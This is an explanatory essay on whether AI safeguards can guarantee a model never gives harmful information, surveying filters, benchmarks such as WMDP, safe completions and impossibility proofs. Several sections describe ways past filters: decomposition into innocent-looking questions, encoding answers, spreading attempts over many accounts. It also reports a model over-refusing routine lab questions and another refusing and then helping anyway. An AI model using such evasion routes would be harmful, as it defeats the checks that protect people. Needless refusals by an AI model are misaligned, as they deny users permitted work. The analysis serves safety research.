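# Can a general-purpose AI system be guaranteed never to provide harmful information?

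## What the guarantee would have to promise

A general-purpose AI model answers open-ended requests on almost any subject, whereas most earlier programs did a single task, such as sorting mail or playing chess. The best known are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which take in text and return text. People use them to write software, ask medical questions and draft letters. Because they cover so many subjects, they may also contain information that would help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, and the companies that run them add safeguards against such uses. Whether safeguards could guarantee that a model never gives out harmful information depends on what "guarantee" means, because people use the word for promises of very different strength.

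### How a model produces text

Developers build a language model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a first stage called pre-training, in which a neural network (a web of simple calculating units) processes billions or trillions of examples. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units. After weeks or months, the developer has a base model, which has learned a great deal but has not been trained on which requests to refuse. In post-training, the developer refines this model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others until tests show the desired behaviour.

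A trained model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The selection usually involves chance, so the same request can produce different answers. The model stores what it learned about chemistry in the same weights as what it learned about cooking, so an engineer can't remove a piece of knowledge the way they would delete an entry from a list.

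The public seldom uses a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and programs that process content. A guarantee could therefore rely on parts of the system outside the model.

### Where the safeguards act

The earliest safeguard is training the model to refuse. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GPT-4-era overview for policymakers, Clifford describes how developers show a model examples of good responses to irresponsible requests, or have people or other AI systems score its responses. Clifford reports that this work cut GPT-4's rule-breaking responses by 82%. It also led models to refuse some harmless requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls such training the first line of defence, but says it is not yet robust enough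 to prevent all misuse.

Developers therefore add filters. A filter is a program that inspects a request or an answer and either passes or blocks it, and many filters are themselves language models. Request filters run before the model writes anything, while answer filters check what it has produced and can stop an answer partway. Reading everything twice takes time and computing power, so some developers use a probe, which needs less computation because it looks for warning signs in the model's internal calculations instead of in the text. Filtering is common across the industry. *Beyond Training* (2026) catalogues documented controls at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though the three do not all enforce them in the same way. In one OpenAI toolkit, for instance, whoever builds the application sets the filtering rules, so the strength of the filtering depends on that customer.

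Account monitoring works on a longer timescale. If a user repeatedly triggers the filter, the company can send a warning, reduce the user's access or close the account. It can also search old records for patterns of misuse that the filters missed. Companies also offer different products to different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations in those fields must apply for Mythos.

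All of this assumes that the company runs the model on its own machines. Clifford points out that someone who has downloaded a model's weights can often switch off its filters by changing a few lines of code.

The usual argument for having several layers is that each covers gaps in the others. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but let much less through when stacked. How much less depends on whether the holes line up. If two filters each miss one harmful request in 100, and their misses are independent, only one request in 10,000 gets past both. If the same odd wordings fool both filters, one in 100 still gets through.

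### Jailbreaks and dual-use information

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, where a single method defeats the safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests.

Other failures involve no trickery, because much of the information is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A company's security staff want to find the weak points in their own software so that they can fix them, and an attacker wants the same list. Anthropic writes in its description of Fable's safeguards that whether the riskiest work of this sort is legitimate depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. A filter that receives only the text of a request has no direct evidence of either, so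 its designer has to choose whether it should block too much or too little. Anthropic chose to block some requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. This raises the rate of false refusals, meaning blocks on requests or answers that the rules permit.

### Four promises

An invented example helps distinguish the possible promises. An office has a safe with a four-digit combination, 3852, and an AI assistant that knows it. The assistant's policy, which defines the outputs it may not give, has two clauses: it must never reveal the combination, and it may answer arithmetic questions about the digits so that employees who half remember the number can check their memory.

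The simplest promise is that no forbidden output ever appears. A filter is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, even if it also blocks some permitted ones. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. An assistant that responds to every message with "I am unable to answer" will never produce a forbidden output, but it is useless. Anyone who offers a sound filter still has to say how useful the assistant remains with the filter in place.

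A stronger promise rules out that escape by requiring an exact filter, which blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines this filter as a function $f$. Let $P$ be the set of all texts that the policy permits. If a text $x$ is in $P$, the filter returns it unchanged, so $f(x) = x$. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with a permitted text, such as a polite refusal. This definition assumes that somebody has decided which texts belong in $P$ and that a program can tell whether a given text does. Deciding what belongs in $P$ takes some thought even for the safe, because "one more than 3851" is arithmetic but gives the combination away. It is far harder for weapons or malicious software. There are also published impossibility proofs about programs that sort texts in this way.

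Engineers more often promise a rate. One version is that, in ordinary use, the safeguards will on average fail less often than a stated figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports measurements of this type. The company tested the model with single harmful requests in seven languages and across 16 areas of its usage policy, with the separate production filters switched off. When developers' software called the model directly, without standing instructions, 94.67% of responses gave no help towards the harm. On the company's consumer site, where such instructions apply, the share was 99.53%. Given a matching set of sensitive but innocent requests, the model wrongly refused 0% in the first setting and 0.34% in the second.

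Failures fell from about 53 in 1,000 to about 5 in 1,000 with no change to the model, so a promised failure rate would apply only to the configuration in which it was measured. It would also apply only to the test questions used. The rate depends on the grading too. Anthropic graded these answers strictly, counting as failures some that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail, and a more lenient grader would have reported a lower rate for the same answers.

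The last promise is that failures stay below a stated rate even when someone is trying to cause them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives it a formula:

$$\text{AdvRobustness}(f) = 1 - \sup_{a \in \mathfrak{A}} \text{Risk}(a, f).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\mathfrak{A}$ is the set of attacks under consideration, and $\text{Risk}(a, f)$ is the damage expected from attack $a$. The symbol sup (supremum) means the worst case, so the most damaging attack alone determines the score. In an average, a thousand weak attacks would dilute one that works.

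What the guarantee promises then depends on what $\mathfrak{A}$ includes. In a 2025 report on its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic aimed for robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model. It assumed that an attacker would need dozens of queries, spread over weeks if not months. In one of its later tests, described in the *System Card*, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model, is told when the safeguards have blocked it, and can go back and try another route. Both are usable definitions of an adversary, but a good result against an attacker with 400 calls is weaker evidence about one with 40,000.

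### Why a low average says little about an adversary

Suppose the filter on the office assistant lets through one in every 1,000 requests for the combination. An employee who asks once, out of idle curiosity, has a 0.1% chance of getting it. A thief rewords the request and tries again, 1,000 times in all. If each attempt has its own independent 0.1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

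$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

The thief's chance of success is about 95% after 3,000 attempts. The filter would have to miss only about one request in 100,000 to keep that chance at 1% over 1,000 attempts.

Independence is a convenient assumption, and real filters can depart from it in either direction. A filter that recognises the subject under any wording might stop all 1,000 of the thief's attempts and make its mistakes elsewhere. Another filter's one failure in 1,000 might come from a particular phrase that gets through every time. Its average error is still 0.1%, but the error is 100% for anyone who knows the phrase, and the thief can share it. The published average is the same for both filters, so it doesn't show which kind the office has bought.

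Monitoring accounts can lower the thief's chance of success. If the office closes an account after 20 blocked requests, a thief with one account and independent attempts has only about a 2% chance of succeeding. With 50 accounts, the chance is again 63%, unless somebody notices that the accounts belong to the same person.

### One answer and many answers

Each of the four promises, as stated so far, concerns individual outputs, but the office cares whether the thief ends up knowing the combination. The policy lets the assistant answer arithmetic questions about the digits, and the thief asks four of them.

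| Question | Answer | Combinations still possible |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 10,000 |
| What is the sum of the first two digits? | 11 | 800 |
| What is the second digit minus the first? | 5 | 100 |
| What is the sum of the last two digits? | 7 | 8 |
| What is the third digit minus the fourth? | 3 | 1 |

If the policy forbids only answers that reveal the combination by themselves, an exact filter correctly passes all four, yet together they let the thief open the safe. Singling out the last answer does not help much, since on its own it would have left 700 possible combinations.

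Glukhov and colleagues call requests of this kind mosaic prompts. Splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless is more commonly called a decomposition attack. They describe a forbidden text $w$ as a structure $S$ applied to permitted pieces, $w = S(\{e_1, \dots, e_n\})$. A user can ask for the pieces in separate conversations, where a filter that judges each text alone cannot take the others into account. They also note that the user must supply the structure, which is sometimes the whole secret. An assistant that recites the alphabet has in a sense provided every letter of every forbidden document, but nobody learns anything from it. By contrast, each answer to the thief's four questions contains information that the thief lacked.

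Testers have found the same difference in practice. Anthropic hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1, and the firm reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests that the policy allows. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the real objective. Six of the ten attempts failed, and the other four produced a working result only with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expected that such weaker models could do about as well on their own, which would mean Fable contributed little.

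A promise about everything a person can assemble must therefore specify more than a promise about one answer. It has to specify whether it covers the answers in one conversation, those given to one account, or those from every system the person can reach. It has to account for what the person already knows, since a thief who has watched an employee dial the first two digits needs to ask only the last two questions. It also has to set a limit on how close the person can get to the full answer. After the third question, the assistant still has not disclosed the combination, but the thief has only eight combinations left to try and can do so in a few minutes.

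## Defining harmful information: the WMDP benchmark

Nobody has a complete list of the dangerous facts about weapons or malicious software. In 2024, a group of academics and technical consultants tried to turn some of that knowledge into exam questions for a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. They called it the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP.

The idea behind such a list is that true statements can still do damage. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In a data hazard, the danger comes from specifics, such as a weapon's blueprint. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, because a capable developer can work out the details. An attention hazard can come from facts that are already public. An adversary has to search countless ways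 to do damage for a good one, so pointing out the most promising saves them work. The fact that anyone could look up an answer is therefore not a complete defence for giving it.

Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to hazardous information was to do nothing, since its benefits may far outweigh its harms. Clumsy attempts to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Almost any useful fact could help somebody cause harm, so a policy needs a narrower test than this definition.

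### Questions close to the danger

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) starts from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. For a cyberattack, these run from gathering information about the target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. Specialists wrote four-choice questions about what an attacker would need to know to take these steps, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The work cost more than $200,000. The original paper describes 4,157 questions, and the current version has 3,668. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on removing knowledge from models, lists 1,273 of these on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

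A public test can't include the dangerous facts themselves, so Li and colleagues asked about their precursors, neighbours and components. A precursor is something an attacker would have to learn first. A neighbour belongs to the same topic but falls just short of the most sensitive material. A component is one part of a larger whole, such as the trigger of a cyberweapon, which also needs a means of infection. For the office safe, a similar test would ask how the dial works, which someone could answer without knowing the combination.

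The team also removed any question that an expert flagged as too revealing. For biology and chemistry, two further specialists examined every question, and lawyers checked the whole set against US export controls. In biology, the team withheld 122 questions through this process and used them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers tried to remove the knowledge from them. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, although the comparison covers only two models and one subject, and both sets of questions came from the same writing process.

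### What a right answer shows

Random guessing gives a score of about 25%. Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. A high-scoring model may also have memorised the published papers from which many of the biology questions came. WMDP measures what harmful information a model could provide, not whether it would provide it, since a model that refuses every dangerous request can have as much knowledge as one that refuses none.

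The researchers also used the benchmark to test unlearning, which means changing a model's weights so that it performs like a novice on chosen topics. Their method cut the biology score of Yi-34B, an openly available model, from 76.3% to 30.9%. Its score on a general exam of ordinary academic questions in 57 subjects fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%, but the losses were concentrated in fields close to the removed topics. Its virology score fell from 56.6% to 27.7%, and its computer security score from 84.0% to 46.0%. The researchers had specified what to remove partly with keywords such as "penetration testing", the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, so the removal also hurts defenders. They did not try to unlearn the chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

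### The tests that followed

Developers still run WMDP, mostly alongside harder tests. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the model scored 71% on the chemistry questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares many WMDP questions to a science quiz and calls the benchmark largely saturated, meaning that leading models score too highly for it to tell them apart. Other researchers have reused the questions to measure how much information leaks across several answers.

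The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to practical work. Its 322 questions focus on troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and the test-taker must select every correct statement. Expert virologists average 22%, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). In April 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave the test to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken it.

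Other tests replace questions with tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives a model software tools and tasks such as programming a laboratory robot, and calls for human baselines so that readers can judge what the model adds. Cybersecurity testers have also moved from questions to tasks, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026). Harder tests can still distinguish between models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing tasks had stopped being informative, but that recent models were still improving on the difficult ones.

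Even a realistic task does not show how much a model would help a particular person. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) define uplift as the improvement over what people achieve with the internet alone, and note that rising benchmark scores are not enough to determine it. Researchers therefore also run trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model.

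### Four ways to draw the line

These tests are based on different ideas of what makes information harmful. Suppose someone asks a model, "Which cleaning products should I never mix, and why?" Whether the answer counts as harmful depends on which of four possible definitions of harm applies.

| Harm depends on | What the filter must decide | Verdict on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Does the text contain a forbidden word or phrase? | Pass |
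| Subject | Is the text about a forbidden topic, such as toxic gases? | Block |
| The recipient's use | Will this person use the answer to hurt someone? | Pass for a worried parent, block for a poisoner |
| Uplift | Does the answer add much to what the person could easily find out? | Pass, because product labels carry the same warning |

A wording rule is the easiest of the four to guarantee because a program can apply it exactly. But if the same parent asks which products "make poison gas", the filter blocks the question, even though the correct answer hasn't changed. A subject rule handles rephrasing better, but here it blocks a warning that prevents accidents. WMDP defines hazardous knowledge mainly by subject, though it favours offensive topics over defensive ones.

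A rule about the recipient's use comes closest to what most people mean by harm, but the only evidence of that use available to a filter is what the user says, if anything. A rule about uplift doesn't require guessing at motives, but it depends on facts outside the conversation. The same answer may help a beginner a great deal and a chemist not at all, and the uplift shrinks once a textbook or another model offers the same help. Some uplift can remain even when the information is public, since a model that picks out the most useful facts from a thousand public documents saves the reader some work.

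Developers mostly use uplift to judge whole models. Under Amazon's framework, a model crosses the danger threshold if its instruction gives a non-expert "material uplift" beyond public tools and research, enough to produce and deploy a weapon reliably. A company can spend weeks testing a model for this, but a filter has to classify text in moments, so it needs a proxy for uplift in the text itself, usually the amount of practical detail.

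### From the request to the answer

OpenAI adopted this approach when it trained GPT-5. Earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one prompt but refused another that asked for the same technical information in slightly different words.

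Their replacement, the safe completion, shifts the focus to the content of the answer. The policy forbids "meaningful facilitation", or help that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. If someone asks how car thieves work, the model may describe common methods in broad terms but may not give instructions. For the cleaning products, a safe completion could give the warning and leave out quantities. Stated intent still counts, so someone who announces a plan to hurt people should get a refusal even to a general question.

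During training, one grading model scores each answer's helpfulness, $h$, and another scores its compliance with the safety policy, $s$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s.$$

In an invented example, a detailed but clearly forbidden answer might have $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, and so score 0. A bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ scores 0.1, while a useful general warning with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ scores 0.6. The formula therefore favours useful caution over a bare refusal. But safety is not an absolute limit, because a complete answer that breaks the policy slightly, with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.7$, scores 0.7, more than the harmless warning.

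To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. In automated grading, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on one type of request, openly malicious ones about illicit acts.

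The released models showed larger gains. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so these gains can't all be attributed to the method. GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders classed 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers still judged about one in ten of GPT-5 Thinking's answers unsafe in their part of the study.

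SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 found that the model sometimes refused a request and then helped with it anyway. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, the model wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts at one dual-use design task, but it usually still submitted a partly correct solution. In other tests, it declined to recommend a tool and then named suitable ones in its "alternative". A grader who looked only at the refusal would count these responses as successes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that its model "refuses or pivots" on 88.9% of harmful requests, and the same caution applies to figures like this. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, keeping the decision to refuse and trying to improve only the explanation and alternatives that accompany it.

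### The argument that no definition can be complete

"Meaningful facilitation" still leaves a grader to decide what counts as meaningful. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no better wording could fully remove this kind of gap, and offers a theorem to prove it. Let $O$ be the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and let $I$ be the information in a written specification. The entropy $H(O)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about the true classification before reading the specification. The mutual information $I(O; I)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that some always remains:

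$$I(O; I) < H(O).$$

A standard identity helps to test this:

$$I(O; I) = H(O) - H(O \mid I).$$

The last term is the uncertainty left after reading the specification. It can't be negative, so $I(O; I)$ can never exceed $H(O)$, whatever the subject. Young needs the stronger claim that the two can never be equal. The proof sketch assumes this claim when it says that harm is external to the specification and therefore contains information that the specification lacks.

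The office safe is a counterexample. Its combination is set in the lock, outside any document. If all 10,000 combinations are equally likely, the uncertainty is $\log_2 10{,}000$, or about 13.3 bits, and a slip of paper with "3852" on it removes all of it. So something can be external in the ordinary sense and still be described completely. Young could define "external" to mean "not fully determined by the specification", but then the theorem is true by definition, and someone still has to show that harm is external in that sense. In explaining how to test the result, Young writes the inequality as $\leq$, which allows equality. Young labels the paper's further claims as conjectures, and in arguing for one of them infers an unavoidable gap from $H(O)$ being above zero. That step fails for the safe too, because the uncertainty about its combination is above zero and the slip of paper still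 removes all of it.

Young also proposes the ratio $I(O; I)/H(O)$ as a measure of safety, with lower values indicating a more dangerous system. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 equally likely answers are harmful. A broad policy blocks 50 answers, including all 10 harmful ones. A narrow policy blocks only nine of the harmful answers. The ratio is about 0.55 for the broad policy and 0.86 for the narrow one, so the narrow policy counts as safer even though it lets a harmful answer through. The broad policy scores lower because it also blocks 40 harmless answers, which makes the system less useful but not more dangerous. So even a correct proof that specifications are always incomplete would not rule out a sound filter, which may block harmless answers as well as all the harmful ones.

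Young's examples are more persuasive than the theorem. In one, a hospital must choose between treating one severely injured patient and five with moderate injuries. Well-informed people disagree about which choice does less harm, so no document can match all their judgements. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) also cites a conjecture that many tasks would take more than a million lines of code to specify formally. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will write a complete definition of harm. They support a conclusion like that of *The Specification Trap* (2025), which holds that fixed specifications are insufficient by themselves but does not call them useless.

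### Specifying only the gravest cases

A company could reply that it needs to define only the few categories of harm in which one failure might kill thousands of people. Some sceptics allow that this may be possible. Young suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) rejects general guarantees but accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. People who disagree about the hospital can still agree that a model should not give the public working instructions for a biological weapon.

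SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes this view of biology, treating most AI use as legitimate and only a narrow slice of information as dangerous enough to secure. Its benchmark consists of 542 prompts, which experts sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. The prompts can't cover every possible request, but they give developers something definite to test against. The experts don't have to agree on every borderline case, because a company can block the disputed requests, much as the WMDP team dropped any question that a specialist flagged.

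Restricting dual-use information hinders people who need it for legitimate work. In SecureBio's tests, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of a set of questions about basic methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The effect on legitimate work also varies by field. Li and colleagues thought a model could lose its knowledge of past biological weapons programmes with little effect on medicine, whereas most cybersecurity knowledge serves attackers and defenders alike. A narrow rule is therefore easier to justify for biological weapons than for hacking, and it does little about fraud or stalking, where an ordinary address or a polite letter can be harmful. Even where everyone accepts the rule, whether a program can enforce it on every possible text is a separate mathematical question.

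## Two proofs that no filter can be perfect

A company needs a program to apply its policy. For some policies, no program can do this without mistakes, however precisely the company words them. Glukhov and colleagues, who defined the exact filter, gave two arguments for this in 2023, one about computer programs and one about encoded text. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long worked out which policies an exact filter can enforce. Their theorem and the 2023 argument about programs both build on a 1930s discovery about the limits of computers.

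### What no program can predict

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts from 1 to 10 stops, while one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number never does. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single program can tell the two kinds apart in every case. Suppose a perfect predictor could read any program and correctly report whether it will stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, loops forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction is wrong either way, so a perfect predictor can't exist.

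Computer scientists call this the halting problem. It is undecidable, which means that no program finishes with the correct yes-or-no answer on every instance.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, generalises this result: every question about a program's behaviour is undecidable unless the answer is the same for all programs. Whether a program will ever delete a file is therefore undecidable, although a simple search can determine whether its text contains the word *delete*.

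The office safe shows why. Suppose it has an electronic lock, the assistant writes programs for the staff, and the policy forbids any program that opens the safe. Take any program A that has nothing to do with the safe, and build a new program with two steps:

1. Run A.
2. When A finishes, open the safe.

If A runs forever, the new program never reaches the second step and is harmless. If A stops, the safe opens. An exact filter would therefore block the new program exactly when A stops, so anyone could use the filter to solve the halting problem. Since no algorithm can do that, an exact filter can't exist. The same construction works with any other forbidden action in place of opening the safe.

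Language models both read and write code, so Glukhov and colleagues concluded that no filter on requests or answers can recognise every program whose behaviour the policy forbids. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes an ordinary-looking program that is hard to classify. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, holds that no such number exists. The program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true, so a filter that proved it harmless would also prove the conjecture.

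Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about all programs. A single hard program does not make a policy undecidable, because a filter could have the right verdict on that program built in. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones. They cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the practical problem is hard anyway. Since that doesn't prove impossibility, they added an argument that holds for texts of limited length.

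### The encoding theorem

Suppose the policy forbids the assistant to reveal the date of a surprise party, so it can't say "The party is on Friday." Moving every letter three places along the alphabet turns this sentence into "Wkh sduwb lv rq Iulgdb." Someone who knows about the shift can reverse it, so they learn as much from the encoded sentence as from the original. Glukhov and colleagues therefore require that a policy forbidding a text also forbid every reversible encoding of it that the recipient knows how to decode.

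They add two assumptions. The model can apply any reversible encoding that the user describes, and the filter, which sees only the answer, does not know which encodings the user knows. Let $\Sigma^n$ be the set of all texts of at most $n$ tokens, and let $P$ be the set of permitted ones. The theorem states that only two policies satisfy the requirement:

$$P = \emptyset \quad \text{or} \quad P = \Sigma^n.$$

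Either the policy permits nothing or it permits everything.

A letter shift can turn one ordinary word into another, so blocking gibberish such as "Wkh sduwb lv rq Iulgdb" would not catch every coded answer. For example, moving each letter of "cold" three places forward in the alphabet gives "frog". If the policy forbade the word "cold", a filter could not distinguish an answer of "frog" that meant the animal from one that was the forbidden word in code.

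The proof extends this to every text by using a wider range of encodings. For any permitted sentence, such as "The soup is hot," one possible encoding swaps it with the forbidden sentence, "The party is on Friday," and leaves all other texts alone. This encoding is reversible because applying it twice restores the original. A model that uses it will write "The soup is hot" in place of the forbidden sentence. The filter receives only the remark about soup and can't rule out that the user knows the swap, so it has to block the remark. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so the policy has to forbid either every text or none.

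The assumption about the model is realistic. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues noted that language models still made mistakes when transforming text, but that a model with access to a code interpreter could do it reliably. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the later version of their paper, gives an example in which GPT-4-turbo returned unsafe answers in encrypted form and other models did not recognise them as harmful. The proof also requires only that the model can apply swaps, not every possible encoding, and a user can describe a swap by writing out two sentences.

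Swaps also show where the theorem is weakest. A user who types "The party is on Friday" as half of a swap has already written the secret down. To learn something, the user needs a code that works on an answer they don't know. That is easy when there are few possible answers, since "hot" could stand for Friday and "cold" for any other day. But nobody could list every possible version of a long technical document, so the user would need a general scheme such as the letter shift. The resulting text would usually be odd enough for a filter to detect. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers typically don't know the permitted outputs beforehand and would have to rely on general schemes.

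The theorem also requires the filter to block any text that could be a code. In practice, a remark about soup is almost never a code, so a filter that considered likelihood could pass it and would occasionally be wrong. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that a filter must fail often.

The encoding theorem's largest limitation is that it covers only filters that look at the answer alone. The user normally has to tell the model which encoding to use, and that instruction is part of the request. A filter that reads both the request and the answer could find the instruction, reverse the shift and read the date of the party. *Position* says that the theorem does not apply to such filters, and the theorem does not apply to filters on requests either. For these, Glukhov and colleagues instead use Rice's theorem, arguing that the instruction can be a complicated program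 and that sometimes the only way to find out what it will produce is to run it. The encoding theorem is thus a good reason not to rely on an answer filter by itself, and one reason to give the filter the whole conversation.

### When an exact filter exists

Amer and colleagues study filters that do see the request. In their model, a generator is a computable function $G$ that takes a prompt $u$ and a random seed $r$, which represents the randomness in the AI's choices, and returns an output $G(u, r)$. A policy is a fixed set $B$ of forbidden texts. A filter, which they call a guard, is a program that takes a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. It judges one output at a time, so their analysis doesn't cover mosaic prompts.

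The paper's main theorem assumes that for every finite string, some prompt and seed will make the system output it. A program that repeats whatever the user types, with no limit on length, would meet this condition. Under this assumption, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

Half of the proof is immediate. If a program can decide whether any given text is forbidden, that program can serve as the filter.

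For the other half, suppose an exact filter exists and someone wants to know whether a text $w$ is forbidden. The filter needs a prompt as well as a text, so they run the generator on one combination of prompt and seed after another until it produces $w$. The search must end because every string is a possible output. They then give the filter that prompt and $w$, and its verdict is correct because the filter is exact. This procedure works for every $w$, so the policy is decidable. Therefore, an undecidable policy has no exact filter.

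Every sound filter for an undecidable policy blocks infinitely many permitted texts. If it blocked only finitely many, an engineer could add them to a list of exceptions and would then have an exact filter, which the theorem rules out. By the same reasoning, a filter for such a policy that passes every permitted text also passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

The result also applies to more sophisticated filters, including language models, because they are still programs. If a filter makes random choices, there is always some output on which it is wrong at least half the time. Training the model to need no filter does not solve the problem. For some undecidable policies, including the ban on programs that open the safe, any generator that produces only permitted texts must leave out infinitely many of them. Auditing is also limited. If a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no auditing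 program can tell in every case, from a filter's code, whether the filter is sound, although people can still prove that particular filters are.

A filter can wrongly block infinitely many harmless programs without denying anyone a harmless program that does the same job. Suppose that a program can open the safe only by using the command OPEN. A filter that blocks every program containing this command is sound, but it wrongly blocks infinitely many harmless programs that contain the command and never run it. Deleting the unused command from any of them produces a program that behaves the same way and passes the filter. Amer and colleagues worry about cases where the blocked text contains a warning or a remedy that people need, but they acknowledge that the theorem does not show that any filter has withheld such a text.

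### From banned phrases to instructions

Whether a policy is decidable depends on what the filter must judge. A list of banned phrases is decidable, because a program can read the text once and check for each phrase. Some rules about structure are decidable too, such as requiring every opening bracket to have a matching closing bracket.

Rules about truth can be much harder. Amer and colleagues consider a policy that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and allows every true one. This policy is undecidable because of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which implies that no program can list all the true statements of arithmetic without including false ones. If the policy covers only statements about addition, without multiplication, it is decidable.

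For programs, Amer and colleagues adapt Rice's theorem. They judge a program by the actions it performs and their order, rather than by the result it returns as in the usual version, because a program can do damage without ever returning anything. Any policy that depends only on these actions, and forbids some programs but not others, is undecidable. Adding a deadline makes the question decidable. For example, a filter can check whether a program will open the safe within 1,000 steps by running it in isolation for that many steps.

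The last case is closest to harmful information because it concerns what a text leads its recipient to do. Amer and colleagues represent the recipient as a function that turns each message into a sequence of actions. They call the recipient instructable if a mechanical procedure can turn any program into a message that the recipient will carry out exactly. Sending such a recipient the two-step program about the safe leads to harm only if A stops. A filter that blocked exactly the harmful messages would again solve the halting problem, so this policy is undecidable.

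An instructable recipient has unlimited time and memory and never makes a mistake. No person is like that, and Amer and colleagues write that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion". It therefore leaves open whether a filter could recognise the messages that would lead a real person to cause harm.

### Where exact filtering remains possible

Every deployed model has a limit on the length of its answers, so it can produce only finitely many, and the forbidden ones form a finite list. A filter that looked up each answer in this list would be exact. In principle, such a filter exists for every policy, even one that is undecidable without the length limit.

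This result is compatible with the encoding theorem, which also concerns texts of limited length, because the two define a policy differently. Amer and colleagues define a policy as a fixed set of texts, so "The soup is hot" is either in it or not. Under Glukhov and colleagues' definition, whether the sentence is forbidden depends on which codes the reader knows, and no list of texts contains that information.

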